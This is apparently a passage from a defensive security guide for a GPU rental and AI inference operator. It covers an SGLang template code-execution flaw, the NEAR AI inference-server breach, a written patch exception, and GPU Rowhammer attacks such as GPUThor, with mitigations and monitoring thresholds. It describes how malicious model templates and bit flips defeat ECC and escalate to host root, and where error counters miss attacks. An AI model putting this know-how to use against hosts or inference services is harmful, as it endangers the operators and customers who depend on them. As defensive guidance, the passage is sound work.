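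| Control | Effect on CVE-2026-5760 |
|---|---|
| Only approved models | Prevents the attack if somebody reads the template before approving the model |
| Blocking the reranking path for everyone | Prevents the attack, because the vulnerable code never runs |
| Local patch with Jinja's sandbox | Stops the template from running commands on the server |
| Login in front of the server | Helps little, because an honest customer can set off the attack |
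| Searching requests for attack patterns | No effect, because the harmful text is in the model file |
| Fewer privileges, no outgoing connections | Limit the damage after a successful attack |

Wiz suggests protecting the reranking path with either a firewall rule or authentication at the gateway. Only a rule that blocks the path for everyone is a real substitute for the fix.

According to Jinja's documentation, its sandbox blocks access to private and internal attributes by default, and one variant also prevents templates from changing lists and dictionaries. The documentation still advises operators to limit processor time and memory, so a malicious template might slow down or crash a patched server.

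An operator who depends on reranking could also have moved only that function to another framework. According to The Hacker News (2026), vLLM had fixed the same kind of mistake in late 2025, and so had llama-cpp-python, another tool for running models, though the report gives no date for that fix. Moving the whole chat service because of this flaw would have made little sense, since a new framework has its own flaws and needs weeks of testing.

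Wiz reports that SGLang's developers accepted a fix on 29 April, nine days after publication, and that version 0.5.11 contains it. The CVE record gained a link to the change on the same day. CERT/CC last updated its note on 27 April, so anyone who reads only the note will still think no patch exists. The CVE record identifies the affected software by the code of a single revision, "8f3097e", which a scanner can't compare with a version number.

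The example company doesn't offer reranking, so it can block the reranking path at the gateway and on the SGLang hosts, in addition to loading only approved models. It still needs the fix, because an engineer may want to try reranking next year with a model from a public site.

### The NEAR AI breach

On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to AI models. The company advertises confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents anyone outside a protected environment, including the machine's owner, from accessing a program's memory.

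SGLang ran inside that environment, where it has to read each prompt unencrypted to answer it, and the attacker's code ran there too. NEAR AI (2026) acknowledges in its incident report that the attacker could have watched requests on that server during the day, including confidential ones. Customers can usually check remotely which software such an environment runs, but this check would only have confirmed that it was running the expected version of SGLang, which contained the flaw.

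From the inference server, the attacker moved on to other systems:

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Didn't protect requests from code inside the environment |
| Separation of the inference server from other systems | Failed: the attacker reached an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated, and downloaded account details of about 100 users |
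| Moving old systems to the protected environment | Incomplete: 18 AI agents ran on an older installation outside it, and the attacker took their chat history, settings and logs |
| Keeping secrets out of logs | Failed for the API keys of two customers |
| Protection of stored Private Chat conversations and files | Probably held: NEAR AI found no sign of access |

The last row is somewhat uncertain because NEAR AI published its report the day after the attack and describes the findings as those of its investigation "to date". However, it also says it has completed a full forensic review.

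NEAR AI ended all active sessions and revoked the administrators' credentials, the agents' tokens and the two customers' keys. It then replaced its remaining credentials. It took Private Chat offline and, according to The Block, paused its cloud service during the investigation. It also installed a fix for SGLang on all its inference servers.

Outsiders can't tell whether that fix was available before the attack. NEAR AI says it reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests it believed the maintainers didn't know about it. If so, the company may have written the fix itself. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI hasn't given a CVE number, named the affected versions or said whether the project has released a fix. The flaw in SGLang's debugging tool became public three weeks earlier, but neither the incident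 report nor the news coverage connects it with the attack.

Other SGLang operators therefore can't look for this flaw in their inventories, but they can make the attacker's next steps harder. The example company's SGLang hosts need to answer the gateway and read from the model storage. If the network blocks all their other connections, code running inside SGLang can't easily reach the customer database or a forgotten test system. The company should also delete retired products along with their data, since attackers can still use them after customers have left.

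Customers of an affected provider have fewer options. Brave, the browser maker, runs some conversations with its assistant Leo in an environment that NEAR AI operates. NEAR AI hasn't said whether the affected server handled any of those conversations, or whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through that server.

### A written exception

The company will sometimes decide to leave a flaw open past its own deadline, even though a fix exists. It should write the decision down, because a spoken agreement has no end date and the person who made it may change jobs.

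Suppose one of the rented hosts, rent-031, runs a customer's training job that will take two more weeks. The job saves no intermediate results and can't move to another host, so a driver update would destroy the work. The company's limit for flaws that let a customer break out is seven days. The exception could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaws | CVE-2026-24190 and the other GPU driver flaws that the September release fixes |
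| Host | rent-031 |
| Owner | Head of the GPU rental team |
| Approved by | Head of security, 4 December 2026 |
| Reason | An update would destroy a customer's training job |
| Controls | No other customer on the host; no network path from the host to the management network or other company systems; internal connection to the management controller off; no company credentials on the host |
| Remaining risk | The customer, or someone who breaks into the customer's container, could take over the host |
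| Daily check | The inventory shows one customer and unchanged firewall rules |
| Expiry | 18 December 2026, 12:00 UTC |
| Reopens early if | CISA lists one of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, somebody publishes exploit code, a second customer appears on the host, or a control fails |
| At expiry | Drain the host, install the current driver, reinstall the operating system and check the controller's firmware before the next rental |

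The company's most important control was moving the other customers elsewhere. The network rules deal with the remaining danger, which is an intruder using the host to attack the company.

The exception ends on 18 December even if the job is still running. The owner then has to ask for a new one, which the head of security can refuse. A third request for the same host would suggest that the customer needs a different arrangement, such as software that saves intermediate results. If someone publishes exploit code on 10 December, the company reviews the decision that day and can give the customer 24 hours' notice, provided the contract allows it.

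The scanner should keep showing the flaws on rent-031 with the label "accepted until 18 December". Many teams set the scanner to ignore an accepted flaw instead, and then nothing reminds them when the date passes.

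## GPU memory flaws that no update removes

The exception for rent-031 can end once the company installs a new driver. The RTX A6000 cards in the 50 rented hosts also have a flaw that a driver can't remove, because it is in the memory chips. Since 2025, researchers have published five attacks that exploit it. The newest bypasses error correction, the protection NVIDIA first recommended.

### Rowhammer and two protections against it

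GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row about every 32 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens one row so often that the neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. Modern memory chips look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but all five attacks got around this defence.

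The program doesn't need permission to use the neighbouring row, which may hold another customer's model or one of the page tables that keep programs out of each other's memory.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that help the card notice and repair changes. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked out from the RTX A6000's behaviour that it keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The outcome depends on how many of those bits flip:

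| Flipped bits in one 16-byte group | Response of the card | Effect on programs |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects it and adds one to a counter | None |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it | Every program on the card stops, and the card needs a reset |
| Three | Can treat them as a single error and "correct" the wrong bit | Programs continue with false data |

The IOMMU is a part of the server that limits which areas of main memory a device can reach. Without it, a program that controls the GPU's page tables can point them at main memory and change anything on the host. The IOMMU restricts the GPU to the areas that the driver has opened, but some of these hold data that the driver trusts.

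### Five attacks

The flip counts in this table come from each team's own tests with ECC off. The last two columns give the settings under which each team achieved the effect.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious effect | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Off | Not needed for the attack |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Access to all main memory | Off | Off |
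| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root on the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Root on the host | On | On |
| | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Root | Off | On |
| | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Root | Off | On |
| | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Root | Off | On |

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first known bit flips in GPU memory. A single flip in another user's model reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attack caused only eight flips in the four sections of memory tested, so the danger seemed limited.

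In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s. The number of flips per gigabyte ranged from 233 to 4,051 between cards of the same model, so a test of one card is a poor guide to another. Once they knew where a card's bits flipped, their program took about a minute on average to gain access to all of the host's main memory. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues achieved similar access and found more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

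Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, but GPUBreach, described in the first section, succeeded with it on. Lin and colleagues corrupted data that the driver trusts, which made the driver write to the wrong places in the kernel's memory. They also stole cryptographic keys and model weights from GPU memory. ECC would still have stopped the attack.

GPUThor removed that protection by disturbing the chosen rows nearly seven times as intensely as GPUHammer, which made bit flips so common that two or three sometimes fell within the same 16 bytes. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the RTX A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the RTX A6000. The often-quoted figure of 23,500 times compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000.

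### What GPUThor can do with ECC on

The team could test ECC only on its own A6000, because the provider of the other three cards didn't let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

In four sections of that card's memory, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct and one triple flip that ECC miscorrected. The triple flip was enough for root access even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 could also be used in an attack, because programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds after such an error. That was long enough to gain root access, but only with the IOMMU off.

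ECC still slows an attacker considerably. On the A6000, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes with ECC off. With ECC on, the team needed about four days to find usable flips and then less than two minutes for the attack itself. These times come from one card, and attacking a more vulnerable one could take less time. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card, which made its memory layout predictable.

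An attacker who only wants to cause damage has an easier task. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped all work on the card. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate, one every two hours, based on a day's test of a single section of memory. If each recovery takes about 20 minutes, a server with hourly errors would lose roughly five and a half hours a day.

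The card also replaces a row of memory after each uncorrectable error, but each section has only eight spare rows. The ninth error in one section marks the card as defective, and reaching that point took 18 hours in the test. A customer could therefore use up a card's spare rows and leave it in worse condition for the next customer.

### NVIDIA's two notices

In July 2025, after GPUHammer was published, NVIDIA wrote that the researchers had shown that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", according to The Hacker News. That was correct for the attack known at the time.

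Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new notice to 21 August, four days before the paper came out, so operators heard about the problem almost four months after NVIDIA did. OSG (2026) summarises the advice in this notice, Security Notice 5873:

- Turn on ECC on all cards that support it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and check that it actually restricts the GPU.
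- Use data-centre cards where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows.
- Review who shares GPUs and how the host separates their work.

NVIDIA still lists ECC as a mitigation but no longer considers it sufficient alone. It also says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root access. That holds for the double flips, but the triple flip gave root access with the IOMMU on, so "block" is too strong for that case.

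The IOMMU adds little overhead on most servers, but ECC adds a noticeable amount. Hu and colleagues report that ECC slows jobs by 3–10%, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and takes up 6.25% of the memory. An RTX A6000 with 48 GB would have 45 GB left. A customer whose job needs 46 GB would have to change the job or rent a second card, so the example company should announce that it is turning on ECC before doing so.

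A driver update could still make attacks harder. Hu and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables physically apart from users' data, or place them less predictably. The gap would need to be wide, because some rows affected others up to 15 positions away. Separating page tables also wouldn't protect one customer's model from another customer on the same card. OSG says a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. The lasting remedies are stronger error correction and better refresh mechanisms in future hardware.

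### Cards with no demonstrated flips

All the flips in these studies occurred on cards with GDDR6 memory from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which came out in 2020. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on these cards and found none:

| Card | Memory |
|---|---|
| RTX 3080 Mobile, A10 | GDDR6, Ampere generation |
| RTX Ada workstation cards, L4, L40 | GDDR6, newer generation |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X |
| A30 | HBM2 |

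The A10 has the same chip generation and memory type as the vulnerable cards, so memory type alone doesn't predict whether tests will find flips. Hu and colleagues also found no flips on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, although *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, by Sims, lists the Ada generation as affected. An operator who relied on that article could replace cards unnecessarily.

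A test that finds no flips shows only that one method failed on the cards tested. Lin and colleagues tested a single gigabyte of memory for each of these models. On the RTX A4500, they found 19 flips with GPUHammer's method and 18,756 with GPUThor's, in the same number of memory sections. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that showed flips in HBM2 chips, so HBM2 isn't immune in principle.

The H100 cards in the example company's chat hosts use HBM3 memory, which none of the tested cards have. HBM3 corrects some errors inside the memory chip, which can hide bit flips from both researchers and operators. This kind of error correction did not stop an attack on DDR5, a type of main memory. The chat hosts are still at much less risk than the rented hosts, because chat users can't run programs on the GPU.

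### Whether the attack code is public

The Next Web reported that the researchers would release the GPUThor code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where they were to present the paper. It is unclear whether they released it. There seem to be no news reports from the three weeks since of a release or of an attack that used the code.

The example company should plan as if attackers had GPUThor. The paper explains the method in detail, and it builds on GPUBreach, whose exploit code is already public. After GDDRHammer came out, Sims wrote that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. That is mildly reassuring, but few operators look for such attacks, and a successful triple flip would look like an ordinary corrected error.

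### Tracking a flaw without a CVE

Because scanners can't report GPUThor, the company can create its own entry for it and treat it like any other open flaw:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MEM-001, the company's own number |
| Flaw | Rowhammer on Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory |
| Affected | All RTX A6000 cards in the 50 rented hosts |
| Required settings | ECC on, IOMMU on and restricting the GPU |
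| Sources to follow | NVIDIA's Rowhammer notices, new papers by the same research teams |
| Owner | Head of the GPU rental team |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or at once after a new attack, a new notice or an alarm |

The entry works only if the inventory records each card's model and memory type. The company should also record serial numbers, because cards of the same model differ so much. The collector has to read the IOMMU mode from the running system instead of relying on the BIOS setting, because Linux can have the IOMMU on and still let the host's own devices bypass its restrictions.

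TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that operators can check ECC status from the host or through the management controller. Checking through the management controller is useful on rented hosts, because a customer who has gained root access could falsify what the host reports.

Error counters give the best chance of noticing an attack. `nvidia-smi` reports corrected errors, uncorrectable errors and replaced rows, but each count has a weakness. Card memory replaces rows only after uncorrectable errors, so a triple flip leaves no trace in the replaced-row count. Lin and colleagues also found usable flips without causing any uncorrectable errors, so a patient attacker might cause none until the end. The corrected-error count should rise during the search, but it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops. With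 ECC off, the strongest test on the A6000 produced about 1,500 flips an hour. At that rate, the count could become unreliable within a few hours, so checking it once a day is not enough.

The company can collect the counters every minute and store them away from the host. These thresholds are a starting point, and the company should adjust them once it knows what is normal for its cards:

| Signal on one card | Response |
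|---|---|
| A few corrected errors in a month | Record them |
| More than 50 corrected errors in an hour | Alert the person on call |
| One uncorrectable error | Reset the card and note which customer was using it |
| A second uncorrectable error within a week | Treat it as a possible attack |
| Warning that a memory section has run out of spare rows | Withdraw the card and examine its history before claiming on the warranty |

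Faulty memory can produce the same signals as an attack. To tell the two apart, the company can drain the host, save the logs and run its own memory test on the card for a day. If errors continue with no customer workloads running, the card is probably defective. If they stop, the company should look at what the customer was running and check the host for signs of a break-in. The customer may be innocent, since a malicious package in their container could have carried out the attack.

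Other vendors need attention too if the company buys their cards. AMD, for example, first published its own bulletin, *GPUHammer* (2025), on 3 December 2025, about five months after NVIDIA's first notice.

### What to do with the 50 rented hosts

The rented hosts combine everything GPUThor needs, namely a vulnerable card and strangers who may run their own programs on it. The company has these options:

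| Option | Remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sharing hosts, with ECC and the IOMMU on | A customer who finds a usable triple flip can reach everyone on the host | Up to 10% of speed and 3 GB per card |
| One customer per card | The same, because root on the host gives access to every card | Little |
| One customer per host | The customer may still become root and attack the company's network, the management controller or the next customer | Unused cards |
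| Only vetted customers or approved programs | Stolen accounts and malicious packages | Lost customers, since most rent GPUs to run their own code |
| Replace the cards | Attacks on the new cards that nobody has found yet | New hardware |

The researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. Keeping them on separate GPUs protects one customer's data from bit flips caused by another, but it isn't enough for the example company, whose customers also share the host. Single-customer hosts are the better choice because they hold no other customer's data for an attacker to steal, although they don't make the attack any harder.

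Suppose each of the company's 50 hosts has four cards, and 58 customers fill 42 hosts. Thirty customers rent four cards each, 20 rent two and eight rent one, for a total of 168 cards. Giving each customer a whole host would take 58 hosts, eight more than the company has, and would leave none free for driver updates.

The company can solve both problems by buying six hosts with newer cards. The eight customers with one card and eight of those with two cards move to the new hosts, where they need exactly 24 cards. The other 42 customers each get an A6000 host of their own, which leaves eight hosts free, enough to finish a driver update within the seven-day limit. The L40 is a reasonable choice for the new hosts because it is a data-centre card, the type NVIDIA recommends, and GPUThor caused no bit flips on it.

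Customers on the six new hosts would still share a kernel and a driver, so ordinary driver flaws would remain a danger. The company could give each customer a virtual machine with its own cards, which might eventually work for the A6000 hosts too. An attacker would then corrupt only the driver in their own virtual machine, and the IOMMU should block the card from accessing the rest of the host's memory. Lin and colleagues ran their cloud tests inside virtual machines and don't report escaping one or trying to.

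The company can take the first step with its current hardware. The rented hosts already need a driver update within seven days, and each has to restart for it, so the company can turn on ECC and the IOMMU at the same time. From then on, it should give every new customer a whole host and restrict what each host can reach on the company's network. Between customers, it should check that the cards still have spare memory rows, in addition to doing the usual wipe and firmware check.

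The company should stop renting out the A6000s altogether if someone shows that the attack works in hours with both protections on, or if its own counters point to an attack on a second host. It could then use the cards to test new versions of SGLang, since only its own staff would choose what runs on them.
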